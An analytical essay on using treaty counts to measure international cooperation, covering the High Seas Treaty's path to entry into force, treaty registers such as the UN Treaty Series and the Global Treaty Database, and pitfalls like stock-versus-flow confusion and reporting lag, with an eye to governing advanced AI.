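# Counting treaties to measure international cooperation, and what the counts imply for governing advanced AI

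## What treaties are and why their number might measure cooperation

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that binds them under international law. It may be called a convention, protocol, charter or simply an agreement, as long as the parties meant it to bind them. Declarations, codes and memoranda that states adopt without legal obligation are not treaties. A bilateral treaty has two parties, and a multilateral treaty has three or more.

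Most treaties are dated and published, so people count them and cite the counts when arguing about whether countries are getting better or worse at cooperating. The number of new treaties per year rose for most of two centuries and has fallen steeply since about 2000. That record might be a reasonable place to start when asking whether governments could bind themselves over advanced AI. How useful it is depends on what a single treaty represents, which is easiest to see by following one from start to finish.

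### The life of one treaty

The High Seas Treaty covers marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, roughly two-thirds of the ocean. Lawyers call it the BBNJ Agreement, for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction". The website Climate Diplomacy traces the talks to a UN resolution of 17 November 2004. A working group met periodically until 2011, when it recommended that states start on a legal framework. According to the United Nations history of the negotiation, a preparatory committee held four sessions in 2016 and 2017, and an intergovernmental conference then worked on the text from 2018 to 2023.

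The conference adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind any state. States could sign from 20 September 2023 until 20 September 2025. High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* explains that signing indicated a willingness to ratify. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, often after a vote in its national parliament, and this can happen years after it signs. The United States signed on the first day but had not ratified by May 2026, so it has an observer's seat and no vote, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* Japan never signed, but it joined in December 2025 by accession, a single step open to states that missed the signing period, as the Dutch government's treaty database shows in Overheid.nl's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*.

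A ratification counts internationally once the state deposits the document with the treaty's official keeper. For the BBNJ Agreement, that is the UN Secretary-General, who does the same job for more than 600 multilateral treaties. Palau deposited first, on 22 January 2024. Under article 68(1), quoted on the United Nations status page, the treaty enters into force 120 days after the sixtieth deposit. *With 60 Ratifications BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, names Sierra Leone as the sixtieth state and Morocco as the sixty-first. Both deposited on 19 September 2025, so the treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026.

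On that day it had 83 parties and 145 signatories, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. The treaty did not yet bind all 83. Türkiye had ratified on 16 January and was bound only from 15 February. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) announced the hundredth party on 23 September. The parties will hold their first conference from 11 to 22 January 2027, more than 22 years after the resolution that opened the talks.

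Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it. When the UN is the treaty's depositary, or official keeper, the Secretariat registers it on its own initiative, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* sets out. Registration normally happens only once the treaty enters into force. For example, states adopted an earlier law-of-the-sea treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, on 28 July 1994, but it was not registered until 16 November, the day it provisionally took effect.

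So a researcher could date the High Seas Treaty to 2023 or 2026, and the gap is wider for some other treaties. The time between adoption and entry into force depends partly on how many ratifications a treaty requires. A UN convention on commercial mediation needed three and took about 21 months, while the treaty banning nuclear weapons needed fifty and took three and a half years. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules for adopting treaties and bringing them into force, did not itself enter into force until January 1980.

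### Common rules and broken promises

States make treaties to solve problems of at least two kinds, and a treaty's chances of working depend heavily on which kind it addresses.

Sometimes states mainly need to do the same thing. *Treaties in Danger?* (Armitage, 2021) describes the postal and telegraph unions that formed in the last third of the nineteenth century, often through multilateral treaties. Suppose two countries exchange mail and each has its own format for addresses and postage. Each would like the other to switch, but both lose if letters go astray. In the table, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

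| Coordination: a postal format | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's format** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both use A's format, B gets 3 and would drop to 1 by leaving, so nobody has to police the arrangement. The hard part is choosing between the two formats, and a treaty helps by settling the choice and making it public.

Arms limits are different. Each country would like the other to stay within the limit while it quietly builds more itself.

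| Temptation: an arms limit | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both break it and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

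Signing a treaty does not by itself change these payoffs, but a penalty can. If every breach brings a penalty greater than 1, keeping the limit becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half the breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. Repeated dealings can also make keeping the limit the better choice, provided each side can see what the other does. Suppose a single breach ends the arrangement for good. Keeping the limit then earns 3 in every round, while breaking it earns 4 once and 2 in each later round, so keeping it is better if the chance of another round is always above one half.

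Military alliances give some idea of how often states break treaties when tempted, since an ally may do better by staying out of a war than by joining it. Armitage, citing work by the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun, reports that roughly a third of bilateral alliance treaties over the past two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. The rate is probably much lower among postal conventions.

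Many treaties combine coordination with limits that each state could gain by breaking. The High Seas Treaty's shared standards for environmental impact assessments are mostly coordination. Its marine protected areas are closer to arms control, because a fleet that fishes where the others have stopped gets a bigger catch. A simple count gives the whole treaty the same weight as a postal convention or an arms treaty. If the total rises because states have signed many agreements on technical standards, that is weak evidence that they could keep to a limit each of them wants to break.

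### From a number to a smaller problem

People who cite treaty counts usually care about the problems treaties are supposed to reduce. Getting from the count to the problem takes a chain of inference: a number of treaties stands for a quantity of commitments, the commitments change what states do, and the changed behaviour makes the problem smaller. As a rough formula,

effect = N × c × b × r

where N is the number of treaties, c the average commitment in each, b the change in behaviour per unit of commitment, and r the reduction in the problem per unit of changed behaviour. Nobody can measure c, b and r this neatly, and treaties interact in ways that multiplication ignores. But the formula does show what a bare count assumes. If N halves while c doubles, the effect stays where it was. N is a good guide to the effect only when the other three terms hold fairly steady or happen to move with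 it.

The number of treaties measures commitments only if the register is reasonably complete, a typical treaty requires about as much in one period as in another, and the states that matter have joined. Even a treaty with many parties can commit them to less than its name suggests. The High Seas Treaty leaves fishing quotas to regional bodies and does not directly regulate seabed minerals, according to National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026). Its obligations also vary by party. Denmark kept Greenland and the Faroe Islands out, and China exempted genetic resources collected before the treaty bound it.

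A commitment changes behaviour only if states do something they would not have done anyway. This is hard to establish, because the states that join a treaty are often those already inclined to do what it requires. In a coordination problem, states mostly follow the rule once everyone knows it. When they are tempted to break it, compliance requires penalties, inspection or the expectation of dealing with each other far into the future. The High Seas Treaty entered into force before its parties had decided how to monitor and enforce protected areas.

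A treaty reduces the problem it addresses only if behaviour changes enough and countries outside the treaty don't undo the gains. In January 2026, only about 1% of the high seas was protected, against a global goal of 30% of the ocean by 2030. The Independent reported that the parties to the high seas treaty could not approve any new protected area before their second conference. Four days after the treaty took effect, a US agency finalised a rule to speed up permits for seabed mining beyond American jurisdiction. The rule did not breach the treaty because the United States is not a party, and ratifications by other countries do not stop a non-party from mining.

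### The case for counting anyway

Despite these weak links, researchers count treaties because the number can be observed over a very long period. Collections of treaties predate the UN by centuries; the philosopher Leibniz published one in 1693, with 224 documents. Historians can therefore ask the same question about very different eras. Armitage cites an estimate by the historian Edward Keene that states made 20 to 30 treaties a year in the 1790s and around 200 a year by 1914. Very few other indicators of relations between states go back that far.

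Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) make the most developed argument for measuring cooperation by counting treaties in *Hegemonic Globalization*. They assembled the Global Treaty Database, which contains about 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020, and use the number of treaties two countries have both signed as a proxy for how closely their policies align. They argue that treaties suit this purpose because they create binding commitments and cover fields from taxation and migration to borders and education. Treaty numbers also vary a good deal, both historically and today, which is an advantage over the usual measures, military alliances and UN votes.

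The economists also have evidence that the number of treaties reflects real cooperation. Countries that sign more treaties with each other also trade more, even after the economists control for tariffs and trade agreements, and the treaties tend to come before the trade. In Eastern Europe after 1990, for example, a surge in treaties preceded the return of trade.

That is decent support for the count as a measure of alignment, which is narrower than cooperation. In the paper's model, countries prefer different policies but gain from choosing similar ones, and each country's best choice depends on what the rest choose. This is the postal table with many players, and success there is little evidence of success in the arms table. A dominant power in the model can also threaten to cut off trade with countries that refuse to align, so more treaties may sometimes reflect more pressure. Broner and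 colleagues show that such coercion can push alignment past the point where it benefits the world as a whole.

### Stock and flow

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from treaty counts. In 2014 the legal scholar Duncan Hollis wrote in *The End of Treaties?*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, that there were "more treaties in force today than ever before in human history". That same year, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters wrote in *When Structures Become Shackles* that "formal international law is stagnating in terms both of quantity and quality".

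Hollis was talking about a stock, the number of treaties in force at a given moment. The quantities that Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters cite are mostly flows, the number newly made in a period. The two are linked by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end of a period = stock at the start + treaties entering into force − treaties ending

The number of treaties in force sets a new record every year as long as more treaties enter into force than end, even if the number of new treaties has collapsed. Figures from Pauwelyn and colleagues illustrate how this happens. They counted the new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade, leaving out amendments and protocols to older ones. The last column below is a running total of their figures.

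| Decade | New treaties deposited | Running total since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 | 36 |
| 1960s | 35 | 71 |
| 1970s | 36 | 107 |
| 1980s | 34 | 141 |
| 1990s | 37 | 178 |
| 2000s | 20 | 198 |

The number of new treaties fell by 46% between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the running total still grew by 11%. Environmental treaties followed the same pattern, according to figures the article takes from Abbott, Green and Keohane. The number in force grew by 146% in the 1990s but by only 36% between 2002 and 2012.

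Both claims can therefore be true, and the people who made them disagreed less than the quotations suggest. Hollis accepted that major multilateral negotiations had fallen off in recent years but doubted that this was more than a fluctuation. A record stock is weak evidence against a slowdown, since a record would be expected in almost any year without mass withdrawals. The stock does indicate how much of international life treaties already govern, but the flow is more relevant for judging whether governments are inclined to take on a new obligation now.

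Writers on the subject easily confuse the two, and also confuse them with a third quantity, the cumulative total of everything ever registered, including treaties that have ended. Hollis supported his claim about treaties in force with the 64,000 that the UN had registered, which is a cumulative total. Armitage says that about 30,000 treaties were "in effect" in 2010 and that the number has since grown to over 55,000, but the larger figure is the number of items in the UN's online collection at the end of 2019. A cumulative total cannot shrink, so 64,000 in 2014 and 55,000 in 2019 cannot both be correct counts of the same thing.

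## Choosing a register and a unit of count

The difference between 64,000 and 55,000 is small for this subject, where published totals range from about 55,000 treaties to "over 250,000". Most of that range arises because compilers cover different periods and count different things. Trends depend on the same choices, so any reported percentage fall in treaty-making depends on a particular register and unit of count, even if neither is stated.

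### What each register holds

The UN Treaty Series is the largest official register. The Secretariat uses it to publish the treaties it registers under Article 102. The United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2020) reports that more than 73,000 treaties were registered between 1945 and May 2020, and that the Secretariat had published over 66,000 of them. The series ranges from loans between two governments to global conventions. It leaves out treaties that governments never submit. It also leaves out treaties that never entered into force, because the Secretariat registers a treaty only once it is in force or states are applying it provisionally. About 1,756 treaties had been registered on the basis of provisional application.

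The list of multilateral treaties deposited with the Secretary-General is far shorter. Its April 2026 edition, the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026), includes treaties that are not in force, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. With rare exceptions, it omits treaties that have a different depositary, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose depositaries are the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. One exception is the UN Charter, which the United States keeps. Some of the listed treaties are regional. A 1957 European agreement on road markings has its own entry, just as the Genocide Convention does.

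Scholars who wanted more than the UN's own records built indexes by hand. Peter Rohn worked on one, the *World Treaty Index*, throughout his career, according to *A Dynamic View of the 20th Century International Treaty Network* (Bommarito, Poast and colleagues, 2010). It covered more than 55,000 treaties of the twentieth century and drew on national indexes, gazettes and official files as well as the UN series. Bommarito and his co-authors extended it to nearly 75,000, according to *A New Online Source for Treaty Information* (Richards, 2011). The index contains data about treaties but not their texts, as the legal blog Slaw noted in a post titled *World Treaty Index*, so it can be used to count treaties but not to find out what they require. Because it covers only the twentieth century, it also cannot be used to measure the fall since 2000.

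HeinOnline's *World Treaty Library*, a commercial database, combines Rohn's work with compilations by Dumont, Wiktor and Martens. It goes back to 1648 and has more than 180,000 treaty records. The number of separate treaties may be smaller, since overlapping compilations can list the same treaty twice.

Other collections are deliberately narrow. Denemark and Hoffmann compiled a set that includes only multilateral treaties and is useful for the centuries before the UN existed. The International Environmental Agreements Database, which Ronald Mitchell runs at the University of Oregon, covers one subject and separates original agreements from later protocols and amendments.

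A national list covers one government's treaties and follows that country's own law and habits. In US constitutional law, for example, a "treaty" is an agreement that the president submits to the Senate for approval by a two-thirds vote. Presidents also conclude many other agreements that bind the country internationally, and the Case Act requires the State Department to report these to Congress. According to Pauwelyn and colleagues, presidents sent the Senate 136 treaties in all of the 2000s, while the State Department reported 313 other agreements in 2006 alone. A researcher who relied on the Senate's list would miss most of what the United States agreed to.

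### Where "over 250,000" comes from

The table compares the main totals. It includes the Global Treaty Database, which Broner and colleagues built to measure how closely countries' policies align.

| Collection | Period | What the total counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Treaty Index, original version | 20th century | treaties | over 55,000 |
| UN Treaty Series, published | 1945 to May 2020 | treaties | over 66,000 |
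| UN Treaty Series, registered | 1945 to May 2020 | treaties | over 73,000 |
| World Treaty Index, 2011 version | 20th century | treaties that entered into force | nearly 75,000 |
| Global Treaty Database | 1800 to 2020 | original treaties, without amendments | 76,849 |
| World Treaty Library | since 1648 | treaty records | over 180,000 |
| UN registrations of every kind | 1945 to May 2020 | treaties and treaty-related actions | about 203,000 |
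| A university library's guide to the UN collection | since 1946 | "treaties" | over 250,000 |

The last figure is from *United Nations Treaty Collection*, a student guide from the Chinese University of Hong Kong Library. It is very unlikely to be a count of treaties. By May 2020 the Secretariat had registered about 130,000 "treaty-related actions" in addition to the 73,000 treaties. An action is something a state does under an existing treaty, such as acceding to it. Treaties and actions together came to about 203,000, so the guide's figure probably includes both and dates from a few years later.

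Of the two conflicting totals given earlier, Hollis's 64,000 for 2014 is consistent with the UN's figure of 73,000 for 2020. Armitage's 55,000 for the end of 2019 looks too low, unless the online collection lacked a large class of entries at the time.

Registers with similar totals can also differ greatly in what they count. The 2011 World Treaty Index and the Global Treaty Database both have about 75,000 treaties, but the index covers only the twentieth century and the database covers more than two centuries, so the database must contain far fewer twentieth-century treaties. Broner and colleagues, who built the database, excluded a lot of material that other compilers may have kept.

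### Building the Global Treaty Database

No single register covers 1800 to 2020, so the economists first combined several. For the years up to 1917, they relied mainly on Oxford Historical Treaties, a digital version of a 234-volume collection that Clive Parry edited between 1969 and 1980. It supplied 8,010 bilateral and 1,100 multilateral treaties. Denemark and Hoffmann's dataset supplied another 527 multilateral treaties. British and American national collections added 1,445 treaties, and two datasets of historical trade agreements added 114.

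The League of Nations Treaty Series was the main source for 1918 to 1944, with 4,335 treaties. League members had to register their treaties, much as UN members do now. The UN Treaty Series was the main source from 1945, with 56,960. Broner and colleagues added 2,013 treaties from American collections, 2,309 from a British one and 916 from China's foreign ministry.

Two collections often list the same treaty under different names. One might have a "Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Sweden" and the other a "Commercial Treaty, United Kingdom and Sweden", and a program that looks for identical titles would count the treaty twice. The economists instead used fuzzy matching, in which a program scores how similar two entries are and treats them as the same treaty if the score is high enough. They set the threshold at 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, and required the year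 and category to agree exactly. They then checked thousands of the matches by hand.

A threshold of 0.6 is fairly loose. They chose it because they worried more about counting a treaty twice than about merging two different ones. The program may still merge different treaties when a government signs two loans with the same lender in one year, because the titles can be almost identical. Requiring an exact match on year can also make the program count a treaty twice, if one source dates it by its signature in December and another by its entry into force the following spring.

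The next step was to throw things out. The economists removed:

- more than 16,000 "subsequent agreements", which typically make small changes to existing treaties
- about 3,000 treaties signed by non-sovereign bodies such as tribes and villages
- 821 treaties signed by colonies
- about 2,000 entries without a date, title or list of participants

Including the subsequent agreements would have raised the database's total by about a fifth, to roughly 93,000 treaties. Excluding treaties signed by colonies and tribes makes sense for a study of sovereign states, but it removes some nineteenth-century diplomacy that a historian of empire would want to keep.

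This was the result:

| Period | Bilateral | Multilateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1917 | 8,373 | 1,381 | 9,754 |
| 1918–1944 | 4,902 | 363 | 5,265 |
| 1945–2020 | 57,565 | 4,265 | 61,830 |
| **All years** | **70,840** | **6,009** | **76,849** |

The paper's counts from each source for the years before 1918 add up to 11,196, which is 1,442 more than the final total for those years. Duplicates and exclusions presumably explain the difference, though the paper doesn't break it down.

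Only about 6% of the documents are labelled "treaty". Two-thirds are "agreements" and 12% are "conventions". Another 10% are in a mixed group that includes memoranda of understanding and declarations. Governments often use those two titles for texts they don't intend to be binding, so the count may include a few non-binding documents. The economists used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to assign each treaty to a single subject category based on its title and any description or keywords.

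Broner and colleagues checked how complete the result was by comparing it with specialist collections of trade agreements. It contained all 948 agreements in DESTA, a widely used collection that starts in 1948, and lacked only 123 of those in two historical datasets with well over a thousand each. They then added the missing agreements. This is reassuring, but coverage of obscure subjects could be worse, because economists have studied trade agreements more closely than almost any other kind.

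The extra national sources are almost all British, American or Chinese, so the database probably captures a larger share of those countries' treaties than of Brazil's or Nigeria's. This imbalance could exaggerate the paper's finding that dominant powers sign a disproportionate share of the world's treaties. The main regressions compare each country with itself over time, which removes any constant advantage in coverage. The worldwide trend should be less affected, since more than nine-tenths of the post-1945 material came from the UN.

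### Amendments, dates and members

Even with a perfect register, a researcher would have to decide what to count as one treaty. The UN's list of deposited treaties gives each new treaty a number and usually files later protocols and amendments under it by letter. Counting only treaties with their own number, as a way to find new commitments, would exclude the Paris Agreement of 2015, which is entry 7(d) in the environment chapter, under the climate convention of 1992. It would also exclude the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols. The International Cocoa Agreements of 1993, 2001 and 2010 would count as three new treaties because each has its own number, although each one replaced the last.

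Counting everything has the opposite fault. States have adopted amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the World Health Organization's constitution five times, mostly to enlarge its executive board. Each set of amendments is a separate entry and counts as much as the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

The choice of date can change a decade's count. The list has 14 numbered treaties from the 2010s. According to United Nations notices, at least four of them entered into force only in 2020 or 2021: the ban on nuclear weapons, the convention on commercial mediation, an Asian agreement on paperless trade and a Latin American one on environmental rights. A count by entry into force would move all four into the 2020s. The date of adoption or signature is the better guide to what governments were willing to agree to at the time, and Broner and colleagues use the date of signature.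 The date of entry into force is better for tracking obligations, and using it leaves out treaties that never took effect.

A researcher can also count members instead of treaties. A plain count of treaties gives the High Seas Treaty, which has a hundred members, the same weight as a bilateral treaty. Broner and colleagues need data on pairs of countries, so they break each multilateral treaty into all the pairs it connects. A treaty between countries A, B and C becomes three pairs: A–B, A–C and B–C. A treaty with n parties becomes n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

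| Unit | A bilateral treaty | A treaty with 100 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 1 | 1 |
| Memberships | 2 | 100 |
| Pairs of countries | 1 | 4,950 |

Multilateral treaties make up only 8% of the Global Treaty Database, so counting treaties mostly measures bilateral diplomacy. Counting each pair of parties to a treaty instead can make multilateral treaties dominate the total. If the average multilateral treaty had just ten parties, the 6,009 in the database would produce about 270,000 pairs, nearly four times as many as the bilateral treaties. A single global convention would then outweigh a year's worth of bilateral treaties, which may be as misleading as ignoring how many parties it has.

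### Allowing for the number of states

There are many more countries than there were in 1900, and more countries can sign more treaties. The same formula gives the number of possible pairs:

50 states: 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs

193 states: 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 pairs

Broner and colleagues put the number of new treaties at almost 200 a year just before the First World War. Pauwelyn and colleagues found 12,566 bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series for the 1990s, or about 1,257 a year. If there were 50 states in the earlier period and 193 throughout the later one, the number of states rose about fourfold and the number of pairs of states about fifteenfold.

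| Measure | Before 1914 | 1990s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaties a year | 200 | 1,257 | 6.3 |
| New treaties a year per state | 4.0 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| New treaties a year per possible pair | 0.163 | 0.068 | 0.4 |

Treaty-making grew sixfold in total and by about 60% per state, but fell by more than half per pair of states. To match the earlier rate per pair, 193 states would have had to make about 3,000 treaties a year. The comparison is rough, partly because some bilateral treaties in the UN series have an international organisation as a party, but no plausible correction would make the three ratios agree.

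Dividing by pairs probably overcorrects for the growth in the number of states. Many pairs of small, distant countries have little to make a treaty about, and they are a large share of the pairs that decolonisation created. A rate per state is easier to defend, although it treats Tuvalu and the United States alike. The choice affects the recent fall much less, because the number of states has grown only slightly since the early 1990s. Allowing for that growth would make the fall a bit steeper.

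### The 1990s against the 2000s

Pauwelyn and colleagues checked several treaty registers for the same two decades, so we can see how far the measured fall depends on the source. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Register and unit | 1990s | 2000s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: multilateral, without European treaties | 206 | 90 | −56% |
| Belgium: all treaties | 813 | 407 | −50% |
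| Deposited with the UN: new multilateral treaties | 37 | 20 | −46% |
| UN Treaty Series: multilateral | 406 | 262 | −35% |
| United States: treaties sent to the Senate | 210 | 136 | −35% |
| Deposited with the UN: all entries, with amendments and protocols | 109 | 77 | −29% |
| UN Treaty Series: bilateral | 12,566 | 9,484 | −25% |
| Netherlands: all treaties | 1,427 | 1,197 | −16% |
| France: all treaties | 1,152 | 991 | −14% |
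| Netherlands: multilateral | 619 | 587 | −5% |

Every row shows a fall of between 5% and 56%. The agreement on direction is good evidence that the fall is real, but it is weaker than ten separate confirmations would be, because a convention that France, Belgium and the Netherlands all signed can appear in each of their lists and in both UN registers. Slow publication also affects some of the figures. Pauwelyn and colleagues warn that Belgium's fall may look larger than it was, because many of its treaties need the approval of several parliaments and the country had a political crisis from 2008 to 2011.

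Part of the spread comes from amendments. New deposited treaties fell by 46%, but all deposited entries fell by only 29%. Subtracting the new treaties from all entries leaves 72 amendments, protocols and similar additions in the 1990s and 57 in the 2000s, a fall of 21%, which is less than half the fall in new treaties. Counting the upkeep of existing treaties as cooperation therefore shows a milder decline than counting only new commitments.

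The French and Dutch figures are harder to reconcile. Subtracting multilateral treaties from the Dutch total leaves the bilateral ones, which fell from 808 to 610, or by 25%, the same proportion as bilateral treaties in the UN series. The Dutch total fell by 230, and multilateral treaties account for only 32 of that. In the French list, by contrast, the total fell by 161, of which multilateral treaties outside Europe account for 116, and everything else fell by just 5%.

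Two neighbouring members of the European Union probably didn't have such different experiences. The French multilateral figure leaves out European treaties, which may have held up better than the rest, while the Dutch figure apparently includes them. The Dutch database also lists 619 multilateral treaties for the 1990s, compared with 406 for the entire world in the UN Treaty Series, presumably because it includes amendments, protocols and treaties that were not yet in force. The two national lists are therefore decent evidence that treaty-making slowed, but they don't reliably show which kind of treaty slowed most.

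The American row in the table covers only treaties that presidents sent to the Senate. The agreements that the State Department reported under the Case Act also declined, from 313 in 2006 to 203 in 2012. These never go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, so difficulty in winning Senate approval can't fully explain the American decline.

With a range this wide, a writer can find a percentage to suit almost any argument, so the choice of register should depend on the question. The UN Treaty Series suits questions about the overall volume of treaty-making. Bilateral treaties make up 97% of its entries for the 1990s, and its total fell by a quarter. New multilateral treaties are a better guide to whether governments are still willing to take on new obligations together, over AI or anything else. Their number fell by 35% in one of the UN's two registers and by 46% in the other.

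The second of those numbers is sensitive to small differences in counting because it rests on so few treaties. Counting the numbered entries in the United Nations list of April 2026 gives 42 treaties from the 1990s and 26 from the 2000s, compared with 37 and 20 in the article, which shrinks the fall from 46% to 38%. The article also reports that states deposited no new multilateral treaties in 2011, 2012 or 2013, but the list has four from 2012 and 2013, including the Arms Trade Treaty and the Minamata Convention on mercury. The list still shows a continuing decline, with only 14 new treaties in the 2010s and five since then.

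## Building the series from 1800 to today and checking it for errors

Fourteen new treaties in a decade is very few for the Secretary-General's list, but the list can't show whether that is few compared with the rest of the past two centuries. The longest series comes from the Global Treaty Database, which gives the number of new treaties each year from 1800 to 2020.

### Two centuries in one series

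Broner and colleagues, who built the database, found that states signed fewer than five new treaties a year before the battle of Waterloo in 1815, about 80 a year in the 1870s, and almost 200 a year just before the First World War. Treaty-making collapsed in both world wars. It grew quickly from the 1950s, peaked in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and has dropped sharply since 2001.

The economists attribute the 1970s peak to treaties on trade, foreign lending, health, the environment and human rights. The count fell in the 1980s, then peaked again when Eastern European and other developing countries joined the Western economic order. The yearly number of new treaties between Eastern European and Western countries had more than quadrupled by 1993.

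The share of sovereign states signing treaties also rose, from less than 30% in the 1830s to about 70% before the First World War and nearly all after the Second.

The table converts these figures into doubling times. Its final figure, 1,300 a year, comes from the UN Treaty Series, which supplied most of the database's treaties after 1945.

| Span | New treaties a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
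| 1815 to 1875 | 5 to 80 | 15 years |
| 1875 to 1913 | 80 to 200 | 29 years |
| 1913 to the mid-1990s | 200 to 1,300 | 30 years |

The first row is the least reliable. Edward Keene's estimate of 20 to 30 treaties a year in the 1790s is several times the database's figure for the years before Waterloo. If treaty-making started from 25 a year in 1795, it took about 48 years to double rather than 15. Keene and the economists agree on roughly 200 a year by 1914, so they differ only about the starting point. The Napoleonic Wars may explain part of the gap, and Keene may also have counted treaties that the economists excluded or that their sources lacked.

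Denemark and Hoffmann, whose collection supplied some of the database's early treaties, reported 150 years of exponential growth in multilateral treaties, meaning growth at a steady percentage rate, in *Just Scraps of Paper?* (2008). Such growth had probably stopped well before 2000, rather than continuing until the collapse. Pauwelyn and colleagues counted 36 new treaties deposited with the UN in the 1950s and 37 in the 1990s. If the number had doubled every 30 years, the 1990s would have had about 90. In the French government's list, multilateral treaties outside Europe peaked at 265 in the 1950s and had fallen to 206 by the 1990s. In both lists, the fall after 2000 followed decades without growth. Only a few years of that fall could have shown up in any register by the time Denemark and Hoffmann published.

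### How large the fall is

Broner and colleagues describe the drop since the early 2000s as comparable, in percentage terms, to the collapses during the two world wars. The UN Treaty Series has 12,972 treaties from the 1990s and 9,746 from the 2000s, a fall of 25%. The fall from the peak to 2020 is probably larger, because the total for the 2000s includes the high years at the start of the decade. Even so, the 2000s averaged about 975 treaties a year, nearly five times the rate just before the First World War.

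The wartime collapses were also much shorter than the current decline, which had lasted nearly two decades by the end of the database. Ten Western European countries signed around 30 treaties a year with future NATO members in 1944 and almost 120 a year by 1949.

The decline's starting date is a little uncertain. The paper puts the turning point at 2001, while the notes to *How superpowers shape trade*, a VoxTalks Economics podcast episode about the paper, describe a decline over the last 15 years. The earlier date fits the UN figures better, since they were already much lower in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Broner and colleagues add that multilateral treaties began to decline before 2001.

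### Fewer multilateral treaties than in the early nineteenth century?

Their most striking claim is that states now sign fewer multilateral treaties each year than at any time since the Second World War, and fewer than in the early nineteenth century. The evidence is an appendix figure that plots new bilateral and multilateral treaties separately for every year from 1800 to 2020.

According to the paper, states signed fewer than five treaties of all kinds a year before 1815, so they signed fewer than five multilateral ones. For the second comparison to hold against those years, states must now be signing fewer than five multilateral treaties a year worldwide.

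We can check this with a rough estimate. The UN Treaty Series had 406 multilateral treaties from the 1990s, and the Secretary-General's list has 42 new treaties from that decade. For the 2000s the figures are 262 and 26, so the ratio is about ten to one in both decades. If that ratio still held in the 2010s, the list's 14 new treaties from that decade would imply about 140 worldwide, or 14 a year.

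Fourteen treaties a year would be a record low for the postwar period, but it is about three times the most that states could have signed before 1815. If the database has fewer than five a year for the late 2010s, the most likely reason is that many multilateral treaties from those years had not yet reached the register. The claim is more likely to hold if "early nineteenth century" includes the 1820s and 1830s, when numbers were higher. The database averages about 12 multilateral treaties a year from 1800 to 1917.

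The comparison also crosses two joins between archives, where the rules for getting into the series change.

| Period | Main source | Multilateral treaties a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1917 | historians' collections | 12 |
| 1918–1944 | League of Nations register | 13 |
| 1945–2020 | UN register | 56 |

Historians compiled the early collections long afterwards, from whatever they could find. The League and the UN relied on governments to send in their treaties. The League's Covenant gave governments a reason to do so by making a treaty binding only once its parties had registered it. Under the UN Charter, an unregistered treaty still binds its parties, but they cannot invoke it before a UN body.

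Multilateral treaties also meant something different in the early period. Until 1871, Germany was a collection of states that made treaties with each other on matters that would now be domestic law. A combined series can support the claim that treaty-making grew enormously over two centuries, because no plausible error is large enough to explain that growth. Ranking 2020 against 1810 is unreliable, because both years may have had only a handful of multilateral treaties and a small error could reverse the order.

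The claim "lowest since the Second World War" is much better supported, because it relies only on the UN-era part of the series and is consistent with the French list. France's multilateral treaties outside Europe numbered 65 in the 1930s, 135 in the 1940s, at least 135 in each decade from the 1950s through the 1990s, and 90 in the 2000s.

### How a reporting lag creates a false decline

A register is always missing some of the newest treaties, because governments take time to submit them and officials take time to process them. Suppose states sign 100 treaties every year, and the register contains 20 of each year's treaties by the end of that year, 50 one year later, 75 after two years, 90 after three and all 100 after four.

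| Year of signature | Treaties signed | In the register at the end of 2020 | In the register at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2017 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2018 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 2019 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2020 | 100 | 20 | 90 |

The 2020 edition shows treaty-making falling by 80% in four years, although the actual rate had not changed. In the later edition, the numbers for 2017 to 2020 are higher, and the apparent collapse has moved to 2021 to 2023. A real fall would stay in the same years from one edition to the next.

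Two editions of a register also let researchers correct the latest count for treaties not yet submitted. If a register usually has 20% of a year's treaties by the end of that year, dividing the latest year's count by 0.2 estimates the final number. This estimate is reliable only if governments are still submitting treaties at their usual speed.

Comparing the April 2026 list with the count by Pauwelyn and colleagues measures lag only if both use the same counting rule. The list has six more treaties from the 2000s, of which lag can explain at most a few. It also has 14 more from the 1950s, and no treaty from that decade was still waiting to be listed in 2014. Most of the difference must come from the counting rule, because many early protocols have their own numbers.

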